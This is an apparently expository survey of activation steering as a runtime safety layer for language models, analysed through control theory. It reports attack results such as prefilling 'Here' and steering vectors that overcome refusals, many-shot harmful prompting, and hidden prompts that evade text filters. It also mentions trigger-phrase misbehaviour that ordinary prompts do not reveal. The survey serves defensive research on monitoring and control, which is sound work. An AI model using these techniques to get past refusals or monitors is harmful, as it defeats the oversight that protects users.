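# Controlling Language Models at Runtime Through Their Internal States: When It Can Serve as a Safety Layer

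## How a running language model can be read and changed from inside

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without retraining it. To produce each word of an answer, the model computes a series of intermediate results, which are lists of numbers. Whoever operates the model can read and change these numbers before the computation continues. A safety layer built this way checks the numbers for signs that the answer is likely to be harmful and, if it finds any, changes the numbers.

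Much of the recent work on such layers borrows from control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps a machine near a desired condition by measuring it and acting on it. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes control theory and language model research as converging faster from 2023 onward. Control theory is attractive because it has precise conditions for when an operator can bring a system back from trouble and when the available instruments would show that trouble. It is less clear whether those conditions carry over to a language model, partly because the answer depends on what inside the model is treated as the "system".

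### From a prompt to the next token

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model first splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation.

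A layer does two things to a hidden state x(k), where k counts the layers. In simplified notation, the equations that Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, give are:

a = x(k) + Attention(Norm(x(k)))

x(k+1) = a + MLP(Norm(a))

Norm rescales the numbers. Attention compares the token with the tokens before it and brings in a weighted mix of information from them. ("Decoder-only" implies that a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones.) The MLP, a small neural network, then works on each token's vector separately. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's the Magic Word?* that attention is therefore the only place in a layer where tokens exchange significant information. Attention and the MLP each add something to the vector and leave its old contents in the sum. Inserting a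 vector halfway up the stack works because the next layer doesn't erase it, although every later layer also reacts to it in ways that are hard to predict.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software normally draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Under "greedy decoding" it always takes the most likely token, which makes the process deterministic. The software then appends the token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end.

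To avoid recomputing the entire text for each new token, the software stores what attention will need again. For each token and layer, it keeps two vectors derived from the hidden state, a key and a value, in the key-value cache. Only the newest token then has to pass through the layers. Because of this cache, a safety layer's intervention on one token also affects later ones. If the safety layer changes a token's hidden state at layer 20, that token's keys and values change at every higher layer, and the model uses them to process all later tokens. The cache of a steered model therefore depends on past interventions as well as the text so far, and nobody could reconstruct it from the text alone, as they could for an unmodified model.

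The amount of data is large but manageable. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers with 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, or about 655,000 numbers per token. A 1,500-token answer produces nearly a billion numbers, roughly 2 gigabytes. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, recorded states from all the layers during ordinary cached generation, with the model spread over four graphics cards, and still produced about 21 tokens a second. Their set-up also lets an operator add a steering vector without an extra pass through the model. An older tool, which reran the model for each layer it inspected, managed 0.6 tokens a second on the much smaller 8B version. This kind of access is therefore practical for whoever runs the model, at least at that size, but a customer who sends prompts to a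 company's server doesn't have it.

### Two clocks

A dynamical system is a system whose state changes over time according to a rule. A language model has two sequences of steps that could count as time, and researchers disagree about which to use.

One is the sequence of layers. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) treats a single pass through the model as a trajectory. The hidden state enters the first layer, each layer changes it, and a safety layer may add a vector u(k) to it between one layer and the next.

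x(k+1) = Layer(x(k) + u(k))

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, also use the layer index in place of time. They present this as a departure from earlier control-theoretic work, which operated at the level of whole tokens. Skifstad and colleagues use the layer index in the same way.

The other candidate is the sequence of tokens in the answer. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, described a language model as a random process that advances by one token per step. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, use this clock too. They take z(t), the hidden state of the latest token at one chosen layer, and write:

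z(t+1) = Model(z(t) + u(t))

The choice of clock affects what can be proved. The layer clock has a fixed number of steps, 80 for the Llama model, and involves no chance, which makes the mathematics tractable. But it restarts with every token, and harm usually depends on the whole answer. Working instructions for a weapon take many tokens, most of them innocuous by themselves. Skifstad and colleagues acknowledge that their planning ignores the token-by-token process, and they reapply the controller on each pass. Karnik and Bansal chose the token clock because they wanted to know whether an answer will turn harmful several tokens later. But they simplify elsewhere, assuming greedy decoding to remove chance and compressing everything the model has stored into a single vector.

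That last simplification, using one token's hidden state as the full state, is nearly universal and deserves some suspicion. In control theory, the state has to include everything about the past that bears on the future. As Karnik and Bansal themselves note, when each time step is one token, the exact state is the key-value cache. Bhargava and colleagues instead use the full sequence of tokens. Both grow with every token. The justification for using a single hidden state is that attention has already mixed the earlier text into it. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, observe that the hidden state of a token in the answer contains information about the question and the whole answer up to that point, and *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) rests on a similar assumption. This is reasonable but incomplete, because the next token's attention goes back to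 the entire cache, so two conversations could have the same vector at layer 20 and still continue differently. A theorem that treats the vector as the full state assumes that this doesn't happen or doesn't matter much.

A designer can use feedback across both tokens and layers. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback along the tokens to decide when to push, and notes that this could be combined with a method that sets the strength of the push from layer to layer.

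### The thermostat and its terms

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting and switches on the heating if the room is too cold. The temperature is the system's state, the heat supplied is the control input, and the thermometer's reading is the output. An open window is a disturbance, which definitions from the University of Duisburg-Essen describe as an unwanted influence on the controlled quantity that comes from the system's environment.

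A thermostat is a closed-loop, or feedback, controller because it acts on what it has just measured. A boiler on a timer is open-loop because it delivers the same heat whatever the temperature. Boyd's *Feedback control systems* compares the two using a metal plate that should reach 150°F in a room at 70°F, where each watt of heating warms the plate by one degree. The open-loop controller supplies a constant 80 watts, so if the room is at 65°F instead, the plate ends up five degrees too cold. The closed-loop controller has a thermometer on the plate and adds 10 watts to the 80 for each degree of shortfall, which cuts the error to about 0.45 degrees.

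But feedback also exposes a controller to its sensor's errors. If the thermometer reads one degree too high, the plate ends up about 0.9 degrees too cold under Boyd's formula. The open-loop controller is unaffected because it has no thermometer.

Carried over to a language model, the terms look like this:

| Term | Heated plate | Language model with a safety layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | Temperature of the plate | Hidden states, including what the cache retains of them |
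| Control input | Heater power | The change that the safety layer makes to a hidden state |
| Output | Thermometer reading | A probe's score, and the text itself |
| Disturbance | A cold room | The user's prompt, and the random draw of tokens |
| Open loop | 80 watts, always | The same vector at every token |
| Closed loop | Power depends on the reading | The change depends on the state just measured |

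A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as harmfulness, from hidden states. The analogy fits less well in the "output" row, because Boyd's thermometer directly measures what matters, the temperature of the plate, while a safety layer measures a probe's score instead of the text that matters.

Placing the prompt in the "disturbance" row also needs some defence, because papers give it different roles. Bhargava and colleagues treat it as the control input, since they ask what the writer of a prompt can make a model produce. They found that prompts of four tokens or fewer could turn some of the least likely next tokens into the most likely one. Karnik and Bansal let the prompt set the initial state and use "disturbance" only for random sampling. Their description fits a single question and answer better, because the prompt arrives before generation starts, but in a longer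 conversation new messages keep coming in midway. In either case, the safety layer does not choose the prompt and has to withstand it, which is what engineers mean by a disturbance.

Someone writing a prompt may be looking for the exact input that defeats the controller, so good performance on typical prompts is weak evidence that the controller will withstand an attack. Soatto and colleagues argued in 2023 that a skilled adversary could steer a model anywhere within the space of meaningful text, but that a designer could also build in safeguards to keep the model out of certain regions, much as a robot's path planner avoids obstacles.

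Researchers disagree about which existing methods use feedback. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the common practice of adding a fixed vector as a simple feedback controller, because they treat the vector as an error, namely the average difference between hidden states on two contrasting sets of example prompts. They build a more elaborate controller on that interpretation. Skifstad and colleagues object that such signals are computed beforehand, so the method is in effect open-loop. Their objection seems right for a vector that the software simply adds, because nothing in the present conversation alters it. RE-Control, a 2024 method by Kong and colleagues, is a clearer case of feedback. According to *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026), it computes a new change at each token from the current hidden state and token scores, in the direction that a learned estimate associates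 with a better final answer.

### Steering and control

Cheng and Amo Alonso also distinguish steering from control. Steering biases the model's internal states or text toward a desired result with no guarantee of success, while control enforces a constraint with a formal guarantee that the states or text lie within a specified set.

Steering a model away from abusive language means finding a direction in the space of hidden states that is associated with politeness, and shifting the model's hidden states along it. Control means first setting a limit, such as a maximum abusiveness score on a probe, and then computing a change to the hidden states that provably brings the score under that limit. LiSeCo makes the smallest change that does this, and no change when the score is already acceptable.

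This usage is far from universal. Most researchers class LiSeCo itself as activation steering, and engineers call any rule that picks an input a controller, whether or not it comes with a guarantee. The distinction is still worth keeping if one asks each time what is guaranteed. A safety layer that may add any vector can easily force one linear probe's score below a limit by pushing the activations far enough along the probe's own direction. How much safety this provides depends entirely on whether the score tracks harm in the text. Cheng and Amo Alonso call control over a model's behaviour an open problem. They claim their guarantee for activations and extend it to text only under assumptions they describe as rigid.

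### Where a safety measure can act

Hidden states lie between two more familiar places to intervene. Developers can change the weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed and that define what each layer computes; fine-tuning does this, and the result applies to every later conversation. Or they can leave the model alone and check the finished text with an output filter, which blocks or reroutes a bad answer. Activation steering keeps the weights and changes what flows through them, for one conversation or even one token. (Cheng and Amo Alonso also count rewording the prompt and editing the final token probabilities as separate options.)

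Tran and colleagues argue for the middle position by listing the problems with the alternatives on either side. Models with safety training still give way to adversarial prompts. Keyword filters miss paraphrases, and a second language model that reads every answer works better but adds computation. A probe on the hidden states is fast and needs little computation, but it only detects unsafe answers and doesn't show how to make them safe.

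An operator can read a model's hidden states without changing them, for example by using a probe to trigger a plain refusal. A safety layer that changes hidden states therefore needs to offer some advantage over this much simpler method.

Karnik and Bansal write such a system in the general form s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t), w(t)), where s is the state, u the control input and w the disturbance. The problem is to find a rule for u that keeps the text safe for every w, including one chosen by someone who knows the rule. The rule can use only what a probe can measure, and its changes must be small enough that the model can still write sensibly. For this to work, danger must be detectable in the hidden states early enough to act, and the permitted changes must be able to prevent it. The controller must also find the right change at each step, even when the prompt is adversarial, and the hidden states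 it treats as safe must lead to safe text.

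## Controllability: what an internal intervention can make the model do

A system is controllable if the permitted inputs can bring it from any starting state to any target state. A safety layer only has to keep the model's answers safe, which is a weaker requirement. Controllability is still the natural place to start because control theory has an exact test for it in linear systems. The corresponding test for nonlinear systems, including transformers, is weaker in a way that matters for safety.

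### Kalman's rank test

In a linear system, the state x is a list of n numbers that changes according to

x' = Ax + Bu

where x' is the rate of change of x, u is the input, and A and B are fixed matrices. Rudolf Kalman, who worked out much of the theory around 1960, gave a simple test. Write these matrices side by side:

B, AB, A²B, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B

The system is controllable exactly when the combined matrix has rank n, meaning that its columns point in n independent directions. The columns of B are the directions in which the input pushes the state directly. The columns of AB are the directions in which the system's own motion then carries that push, and so on. Powers of A above n − 1 add no new directions.

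Take a trolley on a straight track, with position x1 and velocity x2, and a motor that applies a force u:

x1' = x2

x2' = u

Here B is (0, 1), because the force changes only the velocity. Multiplying by A gives AB = (1, 0), which is a change in position. The two columns are independent, so the rank is 2 and the motor can bring the trolley to any position at any velocity. If the first equation were x1' = −x1, AB would be (0, 0), the rank would drop to 1, and no force would affect x1.

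The phrase "however large" points to an assumption in the test. Kalman's condition concerns inputs without any limit on their size.

### Nonlinear systems and the Lie bracket

A common form for a nonlinear system is

x' = f(x) + g(x)u

The function f is the drift, which describes how the system evolves without input. The function g gives the direction in which the input pushes the system, and this direction can now vary with the state.

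That difference can create new directions of motion. A car can't slide sideways, yet a driver can get it into a parking space by alternating between steering and driving. The Lie bracket is the mathematical expression of this effect:

[f, g] = (∂g/∂x) f − (∂f/∂x) g

where ∂f/∂x is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Suppose a system moves along g for a short time t, then along f, then backwards along g and finally backwards along f. If the two motions don't interfere with each other, it ends up where it began. Otherwise it ends up slightly displaced along the line of the bracket, by a distance proportional to t². Sussmann and Jurdjevic (1972), in *Controllability of Nonlinear Systems*, use this picture to explain why brackets count as directions in which a system can move.

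A system passes the nonlinear test at a state x if f, g and all brackets formed from them, including brackets of brackets, point in n independent directions at x. For a linear system, the bracket of Ax and B is −AB, and further brackets give Kalman's remaining columns. Kalman's test is therefore a special case of the nonlinear one, as Hermann and Krener (1977) show in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*.

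Passing the nonlinear test guarantees less, though. Sussmann and Jurdjevic proved that the states reachable from x include an n-dimensional open region if and only if the condition holds at x. Their theorem covers analytic systems, whose equations match their power series around every point. Control theorists call this property accessibility. The open region may lie entirely to one side of x, and the theorem does not guarantee that the system can return from it to x. Hermann and Krener call the corresponding property local weak controllability. It is "weak" because it counts two states as connected even if parts of the path between them run backwards in time, which no real system can do.

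*Kalman's controllability rank condition* (Sontag, 1991) reviews how the rank test generalises to systems that move in discrete steps, as a transformer does. For these systems too, it becomes a test of accessibility.

The stronger conclusion does hold for one large class of nonlinear systems, those with no drift and with inputs that can take either sign. Such a system can retrace any path, so the backward stretches become ordinary motion. The Chow–Rashevskii theorem therefore guarantees that it can get from any state to any other, provided that the brackets span all n directions everywhere and the state space is in one piece. The car belongs to this class. According to UC Davis, Krener's PhD thesis contained a version of Chow's theorem that allows only forward motion in time. Lobry, and Sussmann and Jurdjevic, proved similar results at about the same time.

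### Drift and the way back

A small change to the trolley shows what drift can do:

x1' = x2²

x2' = u

Now f = (x2², 0) and g = (0, 1). The first bracket, [f, g] = (−2·x2, 0), vanishes when x2 = 0, so g and [f, g] don't span the plane there. But the next bracket, [g, [f, g]] = (−2, 0), spans the plane together with g at every point, so the system passes the rank test everywhere.

But x1 can never decrease, because x2² is never negative. From the origin, a strong enough input can bring the system to any point in the half of the plane where x1 is above zero, but to no point where x1 is below zero. Suppose the safe states are those with x1 below 1. A controller can hold x1 constant by bringing x2 to zero and leaving it there, so it can keep the system inside the safe region, but once x1 has passed 1, no input can bring it back.

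A safety layer can change how an answer continues, but it can't take back a sentence the user has already read. If the answer has just given the key step in making a poison, a harmless continuation doesn't help. An operator could withhold the answer until it is complete and discard it if it is harmful, but that would be an output filter. For a layer that works on streamed text, being able to steer the model into many states therefore matters less than intervening before it reaches a harmful one.

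### Why hidden states are easy to control and answers are not

In a transformer, controlling the hidden state is trivial if the operator may add any vector at any layer. On the layer clock, where the safety layer adds u(k) to the hidden state x(k), setting u(k) = z − x(k) makes the vector that enters the next layer equal to any target z. This takes one step and needs no rank test, because the input has as many dimensions as the state. The operator can also do this just before the model converts the final hidden state into token scores, choosing a state that gives the desired next-token probabilities. But the model's own computation then contributes nothing, and whoever picks z has to know what the answer should be.

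So a useful layer has to make small changes, and when their size is limited, Kalman's rank test no longer shows whether the system can be controlled. Consider x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), where u must lie between −1 and 1. This system passes the test. But from x = 1.1, the best input, u = −1, leads to 1.2, then 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6, and no allowed input can bring the state back. From 0.9, the same input leads to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Whether a bounded input can hold the system depends on how far the state has already drifted.

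Stored tokens also make control harder. In a conversation of 1,500 tokens, a safety layer that edits only the newest token leaves the other 1,499 unchanged in the cache. These include the user's request, which keeps influencing every later token. An unlimited change could override that influence at each layer, but a small one may have to counteract it throughout the answer.

Because the model samples tokens at random, the layer controls only their probabilities. Suppose steering has cut the chance that an answer turns seriously harmful to one in a thousand at each token. If the tokens were independent, which they aren't quite, the chance of this happening at least once in a 1,500-token answer would still be about 78%.

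The target of control is a text rather than a vector. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) prove that a model with V tokens in its vocabulary can produce at most V^t different texts of t tokens, even when someone steers the activations at every step. Hidden states vary continuously but texts are discrete, so under greedy decoding a steering vector can grow for a while without changing a single word, until a slight further increase changes one. We can therefore infer little about which texts a model can produce just from knowing which activations a layer can reach.

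### A proof that prompts can control a model

Soatto and colleagues define controllability for text directly, with the user's prompts as the input. They treat the conversation as a sliding window of C tokens. In each round, the model adds a token, the user adds a token, and the two oldest tokens drop out. The last ℓ tokens are controllable if the user can make the window end in any desired sequence of ℓ tokens, from any starting window, with a finite series of inputs.

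Two conditions have been proved for controlling the last ℓ tokens, one necessary and one sufficient. The necessary condition is that, after any fixed choice of the ℓ − 2 most recent tokens, the model can produce every possible next token given the right older context. In other words, the map from older context to next token must be surjective. The sufficient condition is much more demanding. When all but one token in the window are fixed, the map from that one token to the model's next token must be a bijection, so that each choice leads to a different output and every output occurs. Under this condition, there is a change of coordinates in which whatever the user enters at one end of the window moves along one place per round, so the user can reach a target sequence by feeding it in.

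The proof is fine, but no ordinary language model satisfies the bijection condition read literally. For example, "My aunt moved to the capital of France, which is" and "My uncle moved to the capital of France, which is" both lead to "Paris". Soatto and colleagues therefore apply the condition to meanings instead of tokens. They define a meaning as a set of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent, and they postulate that a well-trained model is in effect one-to-one between meanings. They call this postulate the "most fragile element" of their analysis and say that testing it would take experiments beyond what was feasible. Their own experiments test whether models can judge sentences as human raters do, which bears on the definition of meaning but hardly at all on whether a user can steer a model anywhere.

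The result is therefore conditional and covers only prompts. It does not cover hidden-state changes, step-by-step reasoning, or retrieved documents.

### Estimating reachability by sampling

Cheng and colleagues take a more empirical approach that assumes nothing about what happens inside the model. They define the reachable set as all the values that some measurement of the output, such as a toxicity score, can take after t turns, given a starting conversation and the permitted inputs. The system is controllable on a set of values if it can reach all of them from every starting conversation. Because sampling can't check every starting conversation, they also define an α-controllable set, which contains the values the system can reach from at least a fraction 1 − α of them. Their example has four possible openings and a request for a sentence of some length. If each of the lengths 2, 3, 5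 and 8 can be reached from three of the four openings, those lengths form the α-controllable set for α = 0.25.

To estimate a reachable set, divide the measurement into N bins, draw inputs at random from a chosen distribution, run m conversations and record which bins come up. If a bin has probability p or more, the chance that all m conversations miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one such bin is then at most N(1 − p)^m. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives the bound:

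m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

There must also be at least N samples, where N is the number of bins. Cheng and colleagues suggest using just two bins, safe and unsafe, when a finer division would require too many samples. With N = 2, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the formula gives log(0.025)/log(0.99), or 367.04, so 368 conversations are enough. In one check on a small Google model, with ten bins and p = 0.05, the formula gave 104 samples when about 40 would have been enough, a moderate overestimate.

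For a model of any size and design, if none of 368 test conversations produces an unsafe answer, the operator can be 95% confident that unsafe answers have a probability below a threshold p of 1% under the tested distribution of inputs. A service with a million such conversations a day could still produce thousands of unsafe answers. The method can miss any output rarer than p, and lowering p to one in a million raises the requirement to about 3.7 million conversations. Attackers don't draw prompts from the tester's distribution, and Cheng and colleagues say that their guarantees don't transfer to a new one.

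For controllability, the procedure repeats the estimate from k random starting conversations and keeps only the values that appear in all k reachable sets. A value that too few starting conversations can reach will survive all k rounds with probability below (1 − α)^k, which leads to a second bound:

k ≥ log(ε·δc) / log(1 − α)

Here ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include, and δc is the permitted chance of exceeding that limit. With α = 0.1 and ε = δc = 0.05, k is 57. The overall confidence is (1 − δc)(1 − δr)^k, where δr is the chance of error in each of the k reachable sets. If each set were only 95% reliable, all 57 would be right about 5% of the time, so each one needs many more samples than it would alone. With α = 0.1, the target may still be out of reach from up to a tenth of starting conversations, which is a lot if the target is a safe answer.

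In their main experiment, three small models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) write a story with a requested degree of formality between 0 and 1. A separate neural network scores the story's formality. If the score is off, the model receives an automatic reply with the requested formality, the measured formality and the direction of the error. This repeats for up to five turns. With no examples in the prompt, none of the models became fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

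The models also tended to overshoot, even though the feedback contained the exact numbers. In one conversation, Qwen3-4B had a target of 96.31% and scored 99.72%. Its next four attempts all scored between 99.6% and 99.7%, and the last of these four repeated the first word for word.

Across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models could reach a greater share of the formality levels. Accuracy improved mostly among the smallest models and then levelled off. Without examples, even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. These models are small by 2026 standards, and the trend suggests that frontier models would be easier to control in this sense, for users as well as operators.

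A model can perform well on average and still not be controllable. When asked for an even or an odd number, SmolLM3-3B usually produced the right kind, but it wasn't controllable because there were too many openings from which it couldn't reliably produce both. Conversely, two image generators could reach every level of colour saturation, but the level they produced had almost no correlation with the level requested. An input that leads to the target may exist even if there is no practical way to find it.

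All these experiments vary the prompt, so the measured sets describe what prompts can do. The definitions would work equally well with steering vectors as the input. Whether the measured sets are informative about a layer that edits activations depends on how the states that steering produces compare with those that prompts produce.

### Steered states match no prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that adding a steering vector to a model's hidden states produces, with probability one, a hidden state that no prompt could produce in the unmodified model.

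Only finitely many prompts fit in a model's context window, so prompts can produce only finitely many hidden states in a space with thousands of dimensions. Intuitively, adding an arbitrary vector to one of these states is extremely unlikely to produce exactly another.

The proof uses a function g, the squared distance between the steered state from one prompt and the natural state from another, which is zero only if the two states match. If the model uses smooth activation functions, g is an analytic function of the model's weights and the steering vector. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of measure zero, so random weights fall in that set with probability zero. It is therefore enough to find one case, a "witness", in which g isn't zero. Setting the steering vector to zero provides one, because an earlier theorem shows that different prompts almost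 surely give different hidden states. The argument still holds after training, since that earlier work also showed that a finite number of training steps preserves the property.

In practice, people usually steer with the difference between two averages of hidden states, which depends on the model's weights rather than being chosen at random. Mishra and colleagues therefore construct new witnesses. In the simplest one, every layer passes its input through unchanged, and the hidden state shows only the token's position. A match would then require all the prompts behind one average to have one particular length and all those behind the other to have another, which ordinary datasets don't satisfy. They also consider a vector chosen specifically to force a match. It can do so at one token, but the states almost surely differ again at the next.

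The theorem concerns exact equality and implies nothing about distance. Similarly, a real number picked at random is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. The theorem would hold equally for a steering vector a billionth of the usual length, even though the model would almost always write the same text as it would without steering. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work. Their proof also doesn't cover quantisation, which rounds a model's numbers to a small set of values and so makes exact coincidences possible in principle.

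The experiments show more than the theorem does about how far steered states are from natural ones. They used three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position to find the one that reproduces a given hidden state. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from natural states but failed at the first token on steered states, where even the closest candidate was far off. Choosing the nearest token at each position anyway usually gave back the original prompt, which led to an ordinary, unsteered answer. Steering had moved the states well away from any natural state without bringing them near those of a different prompt.

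That search considered only prompts of the original length, so a longer prompt might have come closer. Mishra and colleagues began prompts with up to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers. At 32 and 64 examples, the Llama model refused less and less, as it did under steering, but its hidden states moved further from the steered ones. Prompting and steering therefore seem to produce the same bad behaviour through different internal states.

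A prompt can often have the same effect on the text as steering without producing the same hidden states. Forcing the answer to begin with "Here" raised the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 4% to 93%, against 99% for steering. The measure was crude, since it counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In a version of the model with extra training against internal attacks, forcing "Here" never worked, but steering still succeeded 91% of the time. Evidence about prompts can therefore badly underestimate what an internal intervention can do. This is mildly encouraging for a safety layer, which could use the same kind of intervention to push the model towards refusal. Users may still be able to push back, because their prompts shape the state to which the layer adds its vector.

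### The user as the other player

In the formal results so far, one party chooses the input. A deployed model with a safety layer has two parties, and controllability is good or bad depending on which of them has it. Soatto and colleagues write this version as

x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k), v(k)) + n(k)

where u is the user's input, v is the system's own protective input, and n is the randomness of sampling. If the protective input follows a rule v = g(x, u), then the model and the rule together form a single system whose only remaining input is the user's. The safety requirement then becomes a statement about reachability: the unsafe outputs must be unreachable for the user while the controller acts.

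This is much stronger than showing that the layer can reach a safe state, because it has to hold for every series of prompts. The layer has the advantage of acting after the user, and it can act again at each token, but the user can start over as often as the service permits. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts, and the 368-conversation test can miss attacks with success rates below 1%.

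Soatto and colleagues describe a contest in which an adversary tries to make the conversation toxic in as few turns as possible. The controller tries to delay this for as long as it can while changing harmless answers as little as possible. They expect that computing the solution for a real chatbot would require drastic simplifications, such as treating the model as linear. As an approximation, they suggest simulating how the current partial sentence might continue and intervening when too many of the continuations turn toxic, well before the actual text does.

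They also argue that training the model on toxic text helps. A model that has seen little of it will represent the boundary of the toxic region less precisely, and an adversary will need no more turns, and perhaps fewer, to reach that region. The rule g can respond only to danger that it detects in the state x. If an attack produces harmful text without changing anything that the rule measures, the user's reachable set is as large as if there were no controller.

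## Observability: whether danger can be read from the hidden state

A controller can respond only to what its sensor detects. In control theory, a system is observable if its inputs and outputs over time determine its internal state. The mathematics closely mirrors that of controllability. For language models, "observable" can mean several things, some of which matter much more to a safety layer than others.

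### Indistinguishable states

Hermann and Krener call two states indistinguishable if every permitted input leads to the same outputs from both. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs then cannot tell which of the two the system started in. A system is observable if no two of its states are indistinguishable.

Linear systems again have a rank test. Suppose that x' = Ax + Bu, as before, and that the sensor reads y = Cx, where C is a fixed matrix. Stack these matrices on top of each other:

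C, CA, CA², ..., CAⁿ⁻¹

The system is observable exactly when the stack has rank n. The rows of C are the combinations of state variables that the sensor reads directly. The rows of CA are the combinations that determine how fast the readings change, apart from the effect of the input, which the engineer knows and can subtract.

The trolley on its track has position x1 and velocity x2. If the sensor measures position, C is (1, 0) and CA is (0, 1), so the rank is 2, because two position readings a second apart are enough to work out the speed. If the sensor is a speedometer, C is (0, 1) and CA is (0, 0), so the rank is 1. Two trolleys that start at the same speed, one ten metres ahead of the other, will always give identical speedometer readings, whatever force is applied to both.

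To estimate the state of an observable system, engineers run a simulation alongside it and keep correcting the simulation with the real readings. They call this an observer:

z' = Az + Bu + Ω(y − Cz)

Here z is the estimate, and the matrix Ω sets how much z changes when the predicted reading is wrong. *Observability (deterministic systems) and realization theory* (Gauthier, 2009) explains that if a linear system is observable, the designer can choose Ω so that the error in the estimate shrinks exponentially at any desired rate. For the trolley with only a speedometer, no choice of Ω reliably removes an initial error in position.

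An operator who can copy a language model's entire hidden state passes the rank test trivially, because C is then the identity matrix. But in Llama 3.1 70B that state is a list of 8,192 numbers, which doesn't by itself show whether an answer will be harmful, so a safety layer relies on a probe's score. One linear probe at each of the model's 80 layers would give 80 readings per token. That is far too few to reconstruct the 8,192 numbers within a single pass, but a safety layer only needs every dangerous state to give different readings from every safe one.

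### How an input can hide the state

For a nonlinear system x' = f(x) + g(x)u with output y = h(x), the place of CA is taken by the Lie derivative:

L_f h = (∂h/∂x) f

This is the rate at which the reading changes as the state drifts along f. Taking further derivatives along f and g gives L_g h, L_f L_f h, L_g L_f h and so on. Hermann and Krener proved that if the gradients of h and all these derivatives point in n independent directions at x, the outputs can distinguish x almost immediately from every other state close enough to it. When h = Cx and f = Ax, the gradients are C, CA, CA² and so on, so the condition reduces to the linear test.

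A system can pass this test even if states that are far apart give the same outputs. One of Hermann and Krener's examples is the system x' = u with outputs cos x and sin x. If x is the total angle through which a wheel has turned, the outputs show only where one spoke is pointing. Any small turn moves the spoke, so the system passes the test everywhere. But after one full turn the spoke is back where it started, and the outputs are the same as if the wheel hadn't moved.

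In a linear system, the input can't hide anything. Its effect simply adds to that of the initial state, so if any input reveals the difference between two states, every input does. This is no longer true in nonlinear systems. Consider

x1' = u·x2

x2' = 0

y = x1

The hidden setting x2 never changes. With u = 1, the reading changes at the rate x2, so x2 can be determined from it, but with u = 0 the reading stays constant whatever x2 is. A language model trained to misbehave only when a certain phrase comes up would be similar, since ordinary prompts would not reveal this behavior.

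Gauthier cites a theorem by Héctor Sussmann that an observable system always has "universal" inputs, which distinguish every pair of states, and that in a precise sense almost all inputs are universal. This offers limited reassurance for a chatbot, because the user supplies the input and an attacker will look for the exceptions.

In a linear system, engineers can design the observer and the controller separately, and if each is stable, so is the combination. Nonlinear systems generally offer no such guarantee. Take the earlier example x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), with u between −1 and 1. From 0.9, a controller that pushes immediately can still bring the state back. But suppose the observer's estimate starts at 0 and is exactly right from the next step onwards. The controller doesn't push at first, so the state doubles to 1.8, and no permitted input can bring it back from there. The observer and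 controller each work very well separately, but together they fail because the estimate is one step late. If the designer knows how large the sensor's error can be, a barrier controller can allow for it by keeping the state further from the edge.

### What the text reveals about the hidden state

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) asked in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* whether someone who sees only a model's text can work out what is happening inside it. They counted how many internal trajectories fit the same text instead of using the nonlinear rank condition, because that condition assumes smoothness, which a system that moves between discrete tokens lacks.

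A plain model with a visible prompt has been proved observable. This is not very surprising, since anyone with the weights can recompute its hidden states from the text.

Observability fails once the provider adds something that the user can't see. Liu and colleagues studied four kinds of hidden addition: a constant system prompt made of an ordinary token, a constant vector matching no token, a memory of the model's latest internal output, and a running average of all such outputs. They tested GPT-2 (2019) and LLaMA-2-7B (2023) on up to 100 tokens of greedy output. With an ordinary token as the hidden prompt, the largest group of trajectories with identical text made up 35% of all trajectories for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. The figures were 70% and 15% with a hidden vector, and about 80% and 30% with the one-step memory. A user prompt optimised to expose the differences reduced the largest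 group to 1% in GPT-2, but some trajectories were still indistinguishable.

These percentages are mainly of historical interest, since they depend on the models and on which hidden additions the experimenters tried, but the possibility they point to is still relevant. In one demonstration, two hidden prompts made LLaMA-2-7B produce the same opening sentence, then one answer continued normally while the other sent the reader to a link. Until the answers diverged, no output filter could have distinguished them by their text alone.

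Unlike this outsider, an operator knows the system prompt, and so can recompute the model's hidden states from the complete text as long as nobody steers the model. A probe therefore has no more information than a text filter with access to all of that text. If a probe has an advantage, it must be that the model has already put the relevant information into a form that takes little compute to read.

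### What the hidden state reveals about the prompt

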